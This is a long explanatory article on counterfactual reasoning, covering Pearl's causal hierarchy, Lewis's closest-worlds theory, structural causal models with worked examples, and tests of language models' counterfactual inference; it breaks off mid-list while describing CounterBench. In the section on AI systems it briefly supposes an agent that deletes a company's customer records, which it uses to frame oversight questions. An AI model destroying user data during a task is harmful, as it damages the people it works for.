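# Counterfactual reasoning in AI systems and its use in legal analysis and agent oversight

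## What a counterfactual question asks

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if some fact had been different. Courts use such claims to decide whether a wrong caused a harm. People who oversee AI systems use them to work out which step or instruction made a system go wrong. The idea goes back to the philosophers David Hume and John Stuart Mill, and since the 1990s computer scientists have built a mathematical theory of how to evaluate counterfactuals.

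### Three questions about one collision

A driver going 40 miles an hour in a 25 zone hits a pedestrian and breaks the pedestrian's leg. One can ask how often speeding and accidents occur together, what would happen to the accident rate if every car carried a speed limiter, or whether this pedestrian would have escaped injury had this driver kept to the limit. The computer scientist Judea Pearl put these kinds of questions on three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* calls association, intervention and counterfactual.

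Anyone with accident records can answer the question about association by calculating P(injury | speeding), the probability of an injury given that speeding was observed. This probability doesn't show whether speeding causes the injuries. Drivers who speed may also be tired or drunk more often than others, which could produce much the same pattern in the records.

The limiter question is about intervention, which means setting something from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. A hurried driver with a limiter still drives at 25, so hurry no longer affects speed. Pearl writes the probability of injury under this intervention as P(injury | do(limit)). A randomised trial can estimate the limiter's effect by fitting limiters to half of a large fleet and comparing injuries.

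Only the question about this pedestrian concerns a single past case. It asks for the probability of injury had the car been going 25 miles an hour, given that it was actually going 40 and the pedestrian broke a leg. Everything the crash revealed about this driver, road and pedestrian counts as evidence. No trial can answer such a question directly because, as Pearl points out, nobody can observe how people who received a drug would have fared without it.

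Suppose a trial finds that limiters leave the injury rate unchanged at ten pedestrians per hundred thousand. Limiters might make no difference to anyone, in which case this pedestrian would have broken the leg anyway. Or they might save all ten but injure ten other people by changing when cars reach crossings, in which case a limiter would have prevented the broken leg. The trial results would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true for this pedestrian.

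Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that this difficulty is general. For almost every possible set of causal mechanisms, data from one level are not enough to settle questions at the levels above. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, but knowing the mechanisms does. Someone who knows exactly how speed, braking and impact produce injuries can compute or simulate the answer, and partial knowledge is sometimes enough. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions at the two lower levels.

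The levels are easy to confuse because a group average can seem to answer a question about an individual. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* (Grimaldi, 2026) gives the example of a physician who asks whether a particular patient would have survived without the treatment. The survival rate of untreated patients is relevant, but it describes a group, and this patient may differ from that group in ways already apparent from the illness.

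### Closest worlds, and what stays fixed

Philosophers asked instead how a claim about an event that never happened could be true at all. The most popular answer comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed it in the late 1960s and 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes their work. On their account, "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. A possible world is a complete way that things might have gone, and Lewis took the closest ones to be those most similar to the actual world. Worlds where the driver keeps to the limit and the pedestrian is also wearing armour are too different from the actual world to count.

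The closest-worlds account explains why adding a detail can reverse a counterfactual. If the driver had kept to the speed limit, the pedestrian would have been fine, but if the driver had kept to the limit and the brakes had failed, the pedestrian might have been hurt. The closest worlds with failed brakes are less similar to the actual world than the closest worlds where the driver only goes slower, and the outcome for the pedestrian can differ between them. A rival school holds that such pairs show only that the context changes from one sentence to the next, but it also needs a rule for which worlds to consider.

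It is hard to state a rule for which facts to hold fixed in a counterfactual. Nelson Goodman noticed in 1947 that "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes oxygen, a dry match and much else. One cannot change only the striking and keep every other actual fact, because one of those facts is that the match stayed unlit. Likewise, the broken leg is a fact about the collision, and anyone who holds it fixed has decided the case in advance. Goodman wanted to keep whatever facts would still have held if the match had been struck, but that condition is itself a counterfactual, so the definition is circular.

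Similarity alone does not break the circle. In 1975, Kit Fine objected with a case in which President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles. Most people think that pressing it would have led to war. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity: first, avoiding large and widespread violations of natural law; second, keeping the longest possible stretch of history exactly as it was; and third, avoiding even small violations. Rough resemblance afterwards gets little or no weight. In the collision example, history runs as it did until shortly before the crossing, when a "small miracle" puts the car at 25, and ordinary physics takes over.

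Lewis's ranking has trouble with chance events. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, most people agree that you would have won had you bet. They hold the toss fixed, even though it was a matter of chance and came after the imagined bet. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. The causal models that Pearl and others developed handle them more easily, because they treat chance as part of the background factors, which stay the same unless the imagined change affects them.

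According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary "would" claims are strictly false because physics leaves a tiny probability of almost anything. The argument is difficult to answer on its own terms, but it matters less to a court. Pearl describes a civil court as asking whether it is *more likely than not* that the injury would not have occurred without the defendant's action, and a one-in-a-trillion exception does not change the answer.

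### Would the driver have left home earlier?

Backtracking is reasoning from a supposed change back to what must have led up to it. For example, if this driver had kept to the limit, perhaps they would have left earlier and been in less of a hurry. The car would then have passed the crossing long before the pedestrian got there, and the leg would have been safe for a reason unrelated to the force of an impact.

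Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, present the choice as a dilemma. If the world is deterministic, a different event requires either breaking a law or changing the background conditions. An interventional counterfactual keeps the background and breaks a law locally, while a backtracking one keeps the laws and changes the background as little as possible. In a small numerical example, intervention gives only 3 for a downstream quantity, but backtracking can give 3, 4 or 3.5, depending on which earlier factors change.

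Both readings are legitimate. Psychologists have found that people switch between them depending on context, and von Kügelgen and colleagues agree with the philosopher James Woodward that they serve different purposes. Backtracking suits diagnosis, which asks what must have been different earlier for things to look different now, but it is risky for assigning blame. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives an example in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and only the first person's rock hits it. Suppose that the closest world where the second person doesn't throw is one where neither throws. The bottle survives in that world, so the second throw counts as a cause of the breakage even though that rock never touched the bottle.

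Whether to backtrack matters more than whether to use Lewis's possible worlds or Pearl's interventions. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats Lewis's "small miracle" as a minimal change to a list of causal rules and recovers a standard definition of causation without mentioning interventions.

Ruling out backtracking still leaves the question vague. Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues, in *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*, work through a collision much like this one and ask how much slower the car should go, and from what moment. The choice of moment can decide the case. A car covers a mile in 90 seconds at 40 miles an hour and in 144 seconds at 25. If it slows down a mile before the crossing, it arrives 54 seconds later, after the pedestrian has crossed.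 If it slows down just before the crossing, it still hits the pedestrian, but at a lower speed. Kirfel and colleagues suggest making the smallest change that satisfies the supposition, so the car slows only to the speed limit, and only from where the limit begins. Where there is no limit, they would use normal driving speed, or try several speeds and report the range of outcomes. These conventions are sensible, but two honest experts could choose different ones.

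### Questions that look similar

A prediction concerns a future that is still open. Someone can ask "Will the pedestrian be hurt if the driver slows down?" before the crash, without reconstructing what happened. In *What would have happened?* (2022), the psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg reports testing both hypothetical and counterfactual questions with animated colliding balls. People's judgments of what caused an outcome closely followed their counterfactual judgments, but their answers about hypothetical futures did not predict those causal judgments.

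Similarly worded conditionals can also differ in meaning. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is plainly true, since somebody shot the president. The counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is instead a claim about a conspiracy or a second gunman.

Philosophers often use "counterfactual" for fictional premises too. A puzzle may ask the reader to suppose that cats can talk, or that objects fall upwards, and to reason from there. Such puzzles are only loosely related to questions about what would have happened in a past case, because they involve no actual circumstances that the reader must recover and hold fixed. Being good at following odd premises does not guarantee being good at working out what would have happened in a particular past case.

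The concept most easily confused with a counterfactual question comes from research on explaining AI decisions. A "counterfactual explanation" of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. An insurer's program might rate the driver as high-risk, for example, and the explanation might be that the rating would have been lower with one fewer speeding fine. This describes how the program behaves, but does not show whether the driver would have been safer with one fewer fine, let alone what caused the broken leg.

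### How people judge causes

The best evidence that people imagine alternatives when they make ordinary causal judgments comes from experiments reviewed in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024). One group watched clips of colliding balls and judged whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate. Another group judged whether B would have missed the gate if A had been absent. Across 18 clips, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.96.

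To check whether both groups were simply reacting to how the collision looked, the experimenters made pairs of clips in which the balls collided identically and only what B would have done without A differed. People said that A prevented B from going in when B would otherwise have gone in, but not when an obstacle would have blocked B anyway. Eye-tracking also suggests that people consider what would have happened without A. When asked a causal question, they directed about a quarter of their rapid eye movements to the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when asked only where the ball ended up.

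Gerstenberg's computer model of this process removes A, runs the scene repeatedly with a little random noise, and counts how often B misses the gate. If B misses in three runs out of four, the model puts the confidence that A was the cause at 75%. The model matches people's judgments less well when there is a backup cause. If A knocks a ball through the gate just before B would have done the same, people give A full credit, though the ball would have gone in anyway. Gerstenberg adds a second test, whether a slight nudge to A would have changed *how* the outcome came about, but concedes that this explains only part of the pattern. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, also holds that counterfactual thinking drives causal explanation, but notes that counterfactual and causal explanations can differ greatly in content.

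It is less obvious which alternative to imagine when a case involves people rather than balls on a table. With a driver, for example, one could remove the act, change the intention, or put a reasonable person behind the wheel. Gerstenberg leaves open how people choose among these alternatives.

### Three ways for an AI system to answer

The AI systems that matter here are language models and agents. A language model generates text piece by piece, using probabilities learned mostly from very large amounts of writing. An agent, usually built on a language model, takes a series of actions with tools, such as searching the web, running code or editing files, and reads each result before acting again. The same three questions apply to agents as to drivers. If an agent deletes a company's customer records, one can ask how often such agents delete files, how requiring a confirmation step would change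 that rate, and whether this agent would have kept these records if its instructions had been clearer.

An AI system can answer a counterfactual question using an explicit causal model, usually a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes. Because the model's assumptions are explicit, anyone can dispute them, and the answer is only as reliable as those assumptions.

A language model can also answer directly in text. Given the police report and the question, it writes that the pedestrian would probably have escaped injury. This takes little effort and can be done for any case someone can describe. But the answer alone doesn't show which facts the model held fixed, or whether it gave a statistic about speeding instead of a judgment about this crash.

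The remaining way to answer is to simulate the altered case. For the collision, a system that Kirfel and colleagues proposed in 2023 would rebuild the scene in three dimensions from video, sound and testimony, then replay it with a slower car. Investigators could check the reconstruction against footage they had kept back, but they would have no footage of the altered version to check the replay against. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), Gerstenberg worried that a jury might believe one vivid simulation even though the lawyers could have built a hundred with different endings.

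Counterfactual questions are easier to test on an AI agent than on a road accident, because the agent is software. An investigator who has saved enough of its state can restore that state, change one instruction and run the agent from there. This comes closer than any drug trial to observing the same subject with and without a treatment. However, randomness in the model's output, or changes since the first run to the websites and files the agent uses, can also make the second run differ.

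## How a causal model answers a counterfactual question

The standard kind of explicit causal model is the structural causal model, whose equations make it possible to calculate what would have happened in a particular case.

### Variables, equations and interventions

In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, a structural causal model has four parts:

- background variables U, whose values come from outside the model
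- modelled variables V1, V2, …, Vn
- one equation for each modelled variable, Vi = fi(PAi, Ui), where PAi are the modelled variables that directly cause Vi and Ui are the background variables that affect it
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables

The equations run in one direction, from cause to effect. If exam scores depend on homework, changing the homework changes the score, but changing the score directly does not change the homework. Bareinboim and colleagues also rule out loops, where a variable would be one of its own causes. The values of the background variables U then determine everything else, so all uncertainty about a case is uncertainty about U.

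An intervention that sets X to x replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations and P(U) unchanged. The idea came from economists in the 1940s, and Strotz and Wold named it "wiping out" an equation in 1960.

A dice game shows how setting a value differs from observing it. Someone rolls two dice and records their sum and their difference. If the recorded sum is 2, both dice show one, so the difference must be zero. But if the person writes down 2 whatever the dice show, the recorded sum carries no information about the dice, and the difference is zero with its usual probability of one in six.

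### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the background factors of the case from what was observed. The second, action, is to replace the equation for the variable being changed. The third, prediction, is to compute the outcome from the altered equations and the inferred background factors.

A set of lecture slides from the University of Lübeck works through an example about a student called Joe. X is the encouragement a student receives, H is homework and Y is the exam score:

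- X = UX
- H = 0.5X + UH
- Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + UY

Joe had X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would Joe have scored with twice as much homework?

Abduction means solving the equations for Joe's background factors. UH is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and UY is 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75. UY covers everything else that affected the score, such as talent, sleep and luck. The action step replaces the homework equation with H = 2. Prediction then gives Y = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90, so Joe would have scored 0.4 higher.

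Suppose that background factors average zero across all students, and that someone skips abduction and uses this average instead of Joe's own value. The predicted score is 0.35 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.15, which is lower than the 1.5 Joe actually got. It looks as if extra homework would have hurt Joe, although in this model homework can only help. The 1.15 is actually the average score that students with Joe's level of encouragement would get if someone made them all do two units of homework.

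In Joe's case, the evidence determines the background factors exactly. More often, several values of U fit the evidence, and abduction gives each a probability, P(u | evidence). The probability of an outcome under the intervention is then the sum of these probabilities over the values of U that would produce it.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented drug that saves everyone with a natural resistance to a disease and kills everyone else. A quarter of the population is resistant. Without the drug, 70% of resistant people and 30% of the others survive. Doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people develop.

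In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But only 25% of all patients would survive if doctors gave everyone the drug, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. Neither comparison shows whether the drug would have saved the patients who died untreated. Most of those patients lacked resistance, because resistant people usually got the drug and usually survived if they didn't. In the abduction step, the analyst uses the fact that a patient went untreated and died to lower the probability of resistance from 25% to about 2%. The drug would therefore have saved only about 2% of these patients, not the 25% an analyst would estimate without abduction.

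The same mistake is possible with software. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, use short programs that contain a hidden number. One program draws a random whole number r from 2 to 8. If its input x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. For larger inputs, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If the input was 1 and the output was 5, then r was 6, and an input of 20 would have produced 120. Someone who runs the program again with an input of 20 gets a new r, so the output could be as low as 22 or as high as 160.

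Abduction can also leave more than one possible answer. If the program reported only the remainder after dividing its result by 3, the first output would have been 2, and r could have been 3 or 6. An input of 20 would then have produced either 2 or 0. Vashishtha and colleagues add remainders to their training programs to imitate real situations in which several hidden states fit the same observation.

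### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

All of these calculations start from known equations. Experiments alone often can't supply them, as a small example proves.

Let X be 1 if a patient receives a treatment and Y be 1 if the patient recovers. U is the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and a separate fair coin flip determines who gets treated. In model 1, Y = U, so the treatment has no effect. In model 2, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they match.

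| U | Model 1, untreated | Model 1, treated | Model 2, untreated | Model 2, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
| 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |

In both models, half of the patients recover if treated and half recover if untreated. A randomised trial of any size would give the same results under either model, and so would ordinary patient records.

If a patient received the treatment and recovered, then X = 1 and Y = 1. Under model 1, U must have been 1, and the patient would also have recovered without treatment. Under model 2, U must have been 0, and without treatment Y would have been 0. The two models give opposite answers, each with certainty, so no method that uses only the trial results can determine which is right. Bareinboim and colleagues discuss an equivalent pair of models, adapted from Pearl, in which a treated patient dies and the models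 differ on whether the treatment caused the death.

The models differ only in how they pair each person's two possible outcomes, and a trial can't reveal that pairing. The same is true of the two explanations of the speed-limiter trial.

### Assumptions that narrow the answer

*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* notes that some properties of the equations can be enough to compute a counterfactual, so the full equations aren't always needed. Researchers use the term "identification" for the task of checking whether the available information is enough. A technical report by Bareinboim (2025) describes identification as a procedure for determining whether a given set of assumptions and data is enough to compute the answer to a question.

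Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, review the assumptions that can help answer a counterfactual question when the data alone can't. They describe two groups of patients in which 60% survive with treatment and 40% without it. In one group, the treatment saves 20% of patients and harms nobody. In the other, it saves 50% and kills 30%. A trial would show the same 20-point increase in survival in both groups.

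The probability of necessity here is the chance that a treated patient who survived would have died without treatment. Lawyers and statisticians care about it because it corresponds to the legal question of whether the outcome would have happened anyway. It equals the share of patients whom the treatment saves divided by the 60% who survive with it. That gives 20/60, or 33%, in the first group and 50/60, or 83%, in the second.

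The trial results alone are enough to calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. The treatment must save at least 20% of patients, the difference between the two survival rates. It can't save more than 60%, because only 60% survive with it. The probability that it saved this patient therefore lies between 33% and 100%. A court couldn't determine from the trial alone whether the treatment more likely than not saved the patient.

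The strongest common assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. It narrows the range to a single value, 33%. It also settles the coin example, because it rules out model 2. A weaker assumption is that patients who would survive without treatment are at least as likely as others to survive with it. Under this assumption, the treatment saves at most 36% of patients, and the range becomes 33% to 60%, which is much narrower than before but still not enough for the court. Wu and Wang say that assuming a positive association of this kind is often reasonable in practice.

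Outcomes measured on a scale, such as exam scores or blood pressure, need stronger assumptions. One option is rank preservation, which assumes that a student who scores higher than 80% of students in one condition would also score higher than 80% in the other. Joe's model has this property because setting everyone's homework to a new amount shifts every score equally. Another option, conformal inference, produces a range that contains an individual's effect with a chosen probability. It assumes much less, but Wu and Wang report that the ranges are often too wide to be very useful.

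A trial in which treated patients fare worse would refute monotonicity, but no trial can confirm it, so support for it has to come from knowledge of how the treatment works. For the speeding driver, it's plausible that hitting a pedestrian more slowly never makes the injury worse, but much less plausible that driving slowly for the whole journey never causes an injury, since the car also reaches every crossing at a different time. Wu and Wang recommend giving a range, not a single number, as the normal answer to a counterfactual question. I think they're right, because a single number often depends on an unstated assumption that nobody has defended.

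### Where do the equations come from?

The most practical objection to structural causal models is that nobody has the equations. Bareinboim and colleagues largely agree, and call recovering a full model "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings. They make exceptions for fields such as Newtonian mechanics and molecular biology, where scientists can sometimes work out the mechanisms. Computer programs are another exception, since the code gives the equations.

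Elsewhere, researchers often use a causal diagram, which has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly affect the second. Drawing a diagram takes far less knowledge than writing a set of equations, and a diagram is often enough to predict the effect of an intervention. It is less useful for counterfactuals. For example, a diagram with an arrow from treatment to recovery is compatible with both coin models, so it isn't enough to determine what would have happened to the patient.

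Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, object to the form of the equations too. Structural models usually forbid loops, although supply and demand affect each other. They also assume that nothing inside the model changes the background factors. In an economy, many factors that an analyst leaves out both influence prices and respond to them, so holding those factors fixed while imagining a different price gives the wrong answer. This is a serious problem for a question about a national market over a year, but it matters much less for a two-second collision, because the weather and the pedestrian's bone density don't respond to the car's speed.

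### Forced to attend, or seen to attend

Another objection is that "set homework to 2" doesn't describe a specific event. Joe's parents could have insisted on more homework, or a teacher could have set more interesting exercises, and Joe's sleep and mood might have differed in each case. Wu and Wang say that fixing a variable may not be meaningful when nobody can manipulate it directly, or when different ways of changing it have different consequences.

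An analyst can specify the change more carefully by replacing an equation with another equation instead of a constant. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) calls this an *imperfect* intervention if the new equation depends on the same causes as the old one. A real speed limiter works this way, since it caps a hurried driver at 25 but doesn't affect a driver who would have gone 15 in fog.

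Park and colleagues go further and argue that counterfactuals can include interventions but don't require them. Using ordinary probability theory, they treat the actual world and an imagined world as a pair and assign a probability to every combination of what happens in the two. In their invented example, a student skips a revision class and fails the exam. The probability that the student would have passed is 24% if someone had forced the student to attend, 20% if the student had been seen to attend, and 18% if the student had been free to choose again. A question that begins "if the student had attended" could mean either of the first two.

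The framework covers more kinds of questions than a structural model does, but it doesn't make them easier to answer. Someone still has to supply probabilities for combinations of two worlds, and nobody observes more than one.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues, whose version of Lewis's theory also avoids interventions, compare worlds by the facts and causal rules they share with the actual one. They imagine a video game in which pressing key 3 makes a character jump, but nobody has pressed a key and the character is standing still. Under their definition, it is true only that the character *might* have jumped if the player had pressed key 3. In one of the closest worlds the character jumps, and in another it stays still because the rule linking the key to the jump no longer holds. To conclude that it *would* have jumped, we must also assume that the rule still holds. Pearl's method already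 includes this assumption, because intervening on the key does not change the rule for jumping.

### Would the coin have landed the same way?

The most fundamental objection is that the three steps assume each person has a definite outcome under each condition, even the condition that never occurred. If recovery is partly random, there may be no fact about whether this patient would have recovered without treatment, only a probability. Bareinboim and colleagues mention the statistician Philip Dawid among those who have doubted whether the counterfactual level is meaningful.

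Structural models avoid this problem by treating chance as one of the background factors, as with the coin toss in the declined bet. Wu and Wang describe the assumption of definite outcomes as mainly a working device for reasoning about individuals. That seems a fair defence when "chance" stands for unmeasured details, such as a patient's genes or the exact angle of an impact, but it is weaker when the process really is random.

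When outcomes depend partly on chance, an analyst has to decide how much luck the actual and counterfactual worlds share. Park and colleagues make this decision explicit. Both worlds can share a single coin toss, or each can have its own independent toss. They also describe patients with a 90% survival rate whose underlying health is the same in both worlds, while the rest of their luck is not. A patient who survived in the actual world would have about a 99% chance of surviving in the counterfactual one, and a patient who died would have a 10% chance. Both figures differ from 90% because the actual outcome gives information about the patient's health, but neither counterfactual outcome is certain.

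Counterfactuals are hardest to evaluate in quantum physics, because on the usual view nothing fixes the result of a measurement in advance. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) analyses such measurements with "hybrid" causal models instead of Pearl's classical ones. Few disputes about accidents or software will depend on this. But many AI systems draw random numbers as they run, and anyone who re-runs one has to decide whether to hold those draws fixed.

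### World models that learn from experience

When nobody can write the equations, a computer can try to learn a substitute from data. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. Engineers use world models to train robots and to plan routes for self-driving cars. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, define one as a system that estimates

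p(s′, o′, r | s, a)

where s is the hidden state of the environment now, a is the action taken, s′ is the next state, o′ is the next observation and r is the reward. Since the true state is usually hidden, a component called an encoder estimates it from the observations and actions so far.

A world model can imitate all three of Pearl's steps. The encoder estimates the hidden state from the record, which corresponds to abduction. The user then substitutes a different action, and the model predicts the consequences one step at a time. Researchers call the resulting sequence a counterfactual rollout. They also use the term for planning, as when a self-driving car compares possible manoeuvres before choosing one. Those comparisons are predictions, so the model doesn't have to explain an outcome that has already occurred.

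The difference matters because an encoder built for planning uses only observations from before the action. Suppose a car brakes on a road that looks dry, skids on invisible ice and hits a barrier. An investigator asks whether the car would have stopped in time if it had braked a second earlier. Nothing in the camera footage before the skid suggested ice, so the encoder estimates a dry road and the rollout shows the car stopping safely. Proper abduction would also use the skid as evidence and infer the ice, and the rollout might then show the car crashing anyway.

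Even with the full record, the encoder may produce the wrong hidden state. Worn tyres could also have caused the skid, and they would have different implications for a question about another road. The hidden state may also omit details the investigator needs. Zidan and colleagues describe MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, as learning to predict only the quantities relevant to planning. A state that is adequate for planning can lack details needed to explain a past move.

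Randomness during the rollout is another source of error. If a gust of wind pushed the car just after it braked, the investigator wants to keep the gust and change only the braking. If the model draws new random weather for each rollout, it gives the range of outcomes for cars in similar conditions, which is the same mistake as using the average student in place of Joe. Small errors also accumulate, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. Zidan and colleagues list these compounding errors among the field's persistent problems.

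Running the model with the action that was actually taken is a useful check. In a structural causal model, setting a variable to the value it already had changes nothing, so the prediction must match the real outcome. If a world model infers a hidden state and then fails to reproduce the skid, either the inferred state or the learned dynamics must be wrong. But a model can pass this check and still get the counterfactual wrong. Both coin models reproduce the treated patient's recovery, yet they predict different outcomes without the treatment.

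## Tests of counterfactual inference in language models

A language model doesn't come with equations that researchers can inspect, so they test its counterfactual reasoning with problems whose answers they already know. A complete test requires all three of Pearl's steps, but Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many published tests leave out the first, abduction. A model can pass such a test by reasoning only about interventions, so its score overstates how well it handles counterfactuals.

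### A lunch order with a hidden fee

Vashishtha and colleagues pair word problems that differ in a single detail. In one problem, an office orders catering trays for lunch at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. Given that the bill for six trays is $353.88, the solver must work out what 11 trays would have cost. Six discounted trays come to 6 × $68 × 0.86 = $350.88, so the fees must be the remaining $3, or 50 cents per tray. Eleven trays would have cost 11 × $68 × 0.86 + 11 × $0.50 = $648.78.

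The other problem is the same except that it states the 50-cent fee. The answer is still $648.78, but a solver no longer needs the actual bill to find it. Both problems are worded as counterfactuals, but only the one with the hidden fee requires abduction, while the one with the stated fee is a question about intervention.

The pair suggests a check for other tests. If the answer would stay the same with the actual outcome deleted, the question doesn't need abduction. Many tests fail this check. In 2024, for example, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 sums in unfamiliar number bases. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9 it is 100. A model that answers 89 has failed to use base 9, but the problem includes no actual outcome from which to infer hidden facts. Vashishtha and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers who use the word "counterfactual" this way were studying robustness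 or bias, not causal reasoning.

Two older benchmarks, CRASS and CLadder, still appear in newer studies. CRASS, which Frohberg and Binder published in 2022, has 274 multiple-choice "what if" questions. CLadder, which Jin and colleagues published in 2023, puts formal problems from all three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy into everyday language. CLadder is better grounded in causal theory, but Vashishtha and colleagues point out that some of its problems require specialist methods, which makes it hard to tell why a model got one wrong.

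### Programs with hidden numbers

Vashishtha and colleagues generate Python programs like the earlier example with the hidden number r to produce many problems that need abduction. The model sees the program, one input and the resulting output, and must list every output that a different input could have produced with r unchanged. Each problem has an interventional version that reveals r. The researchers can find the correct answers by running the program, so nobody has to judge which answers are correct.

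Claude 4 Sonnet drafted templates for the programs and blocks of code to fill them, and the researchers checked both by hand. They used short programs with simple if-else conditions for both training and testing. They used three harder kinds only for testing: longer programs with nested conditions, programs with three hidden numbers, and programs with while loops, which repeat a block of code as long as a condition holds.

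One of the loop programs returned 36 for an input of 10, and the task is to work out what it would have returned for an input of 8. The program adds an unknown number r on every pass but sometimes subtracts 5, depending on its running totals, so no simple formula recovers r from 36. Trying whole numbers one at a time shows that only r = 9 produces 36, and with that value the program would have returned 23 for an input of 8.

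The table gives the percentage of problems for which each model listed exactly the right set of outputs. The last two rows are for versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that the researchers trained on the short programs.

| Model | Short if-else | Long if-else | Three hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 90.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
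| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 32.9 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Vashishtha and colleagues also tested larger Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.3 70B and two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer. They report that o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate on counterfactual problems than on interventional ones. They also write that reasoning models get less than half of the counterfactual problems right, but in their results o4-mini falls below half only on programs with three hidden numbers.

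Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A counterfactual problem may have several correct answers, but only one if r is revealed. Under exact-match scoring, a model that finds only one of two possible outputs gets no credit. On the short programs, o4-mini's score rises from 76.2 under exact match to 91.1 under F1, which gives credit for partly correct lists.

The word problems are better evidence because each version has only one correct answer. GPT-4o solved 93.1% of them when the problem stated the hidden amount and 68.6% when it didn't. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 82.2%. The version that leaves out the amount also takes more arithmetic, so some of these errors could be calculation mistakes by a model that had the right method.

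Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the models' written reasoning separately for method and calculation. Larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately than smaller ones but were no better at inferring the hidden number and then using it. The 7-billion-parameter model got higher grades for method than the 32-billion-parameter model on three of the four kinds of program.

Some of the reasoning was wrong. One model skipped abduction altogether by assuming that r was 3 because the problem would otherwise be too complex. But the grading also marked down models that listed possible values of r until one fitted, which seems too harsh. Searching for the values that reproduce the observed output is a slow but valid form of abduction, and it's hard to see a better one for the loop program above.

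The models were instructed not to run code. An agent with a Python tool could try every value of r, so these results don't predict how well it would do on the same problems. They are more relevant to cases that exist only as a written description, where the agent has no program to run.

### What training changed

Vashishtha and colleagues compared two ways of training small Qwen2.5 models on the short if-else programs. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own solutions and received a reward only when its list of answers was exactly right.

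Supervised training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 13.9% to 59.0% on new programs of the kind it had trained on. The gain was only about five points on programs with three hidden numbers, and the score fell slightly on programs with loops. Training did not help with the word problems. A possible reason, based on the models' written reasoning, is that they often resorted to guessing a value or endlessly splitting the problem into cases when an unfamiliar program made r harder to infer.

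Reinforcement learning helped on every kind of program and on the word problems, which contain no code. This is fairly good evidence that the models learned a method and not just what a solution looks like. Reinforcement learning also brought the 7-billion-parameter model roughly level with the untrained 72-billion-parameter model on the less familiar programs. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, supervised training still worked much better on the short programs, at 44.4% against 20.2% for reinforcement learning.

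The score on loops more than doubled but remained low, rising from 3.3% to 8.1%, and most of the remaining errors there were in calculation. Without this special training, o4-mini scored 74.4% on the same problems. General training in reasoning may therefore matter more than practice on counterfactuals, at least for models this small.

### Invented names and stated rules

*CounterBench*, by Chen, Singh and colleagues, tests whether models can apply formal causal rules without drawing on what they already know about the world. Its 1,200 yes-or-no questions are about events with invented names such as "Ziklo", so that knowledge doesn't help. A typical question states that one event causes another, which causes a third, and so on, and then asks whether the last would occur if the first had not.

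Each question involves between five and nine events. Some of the causal graphs are simple chains, and in others an event needs two causes together or affects a later event by more than one route. There are five types of question:

- *Basic* questions change one event.
- *Joint* questions change two at once.
- *Nested* questions make one supposition and then add another within it.
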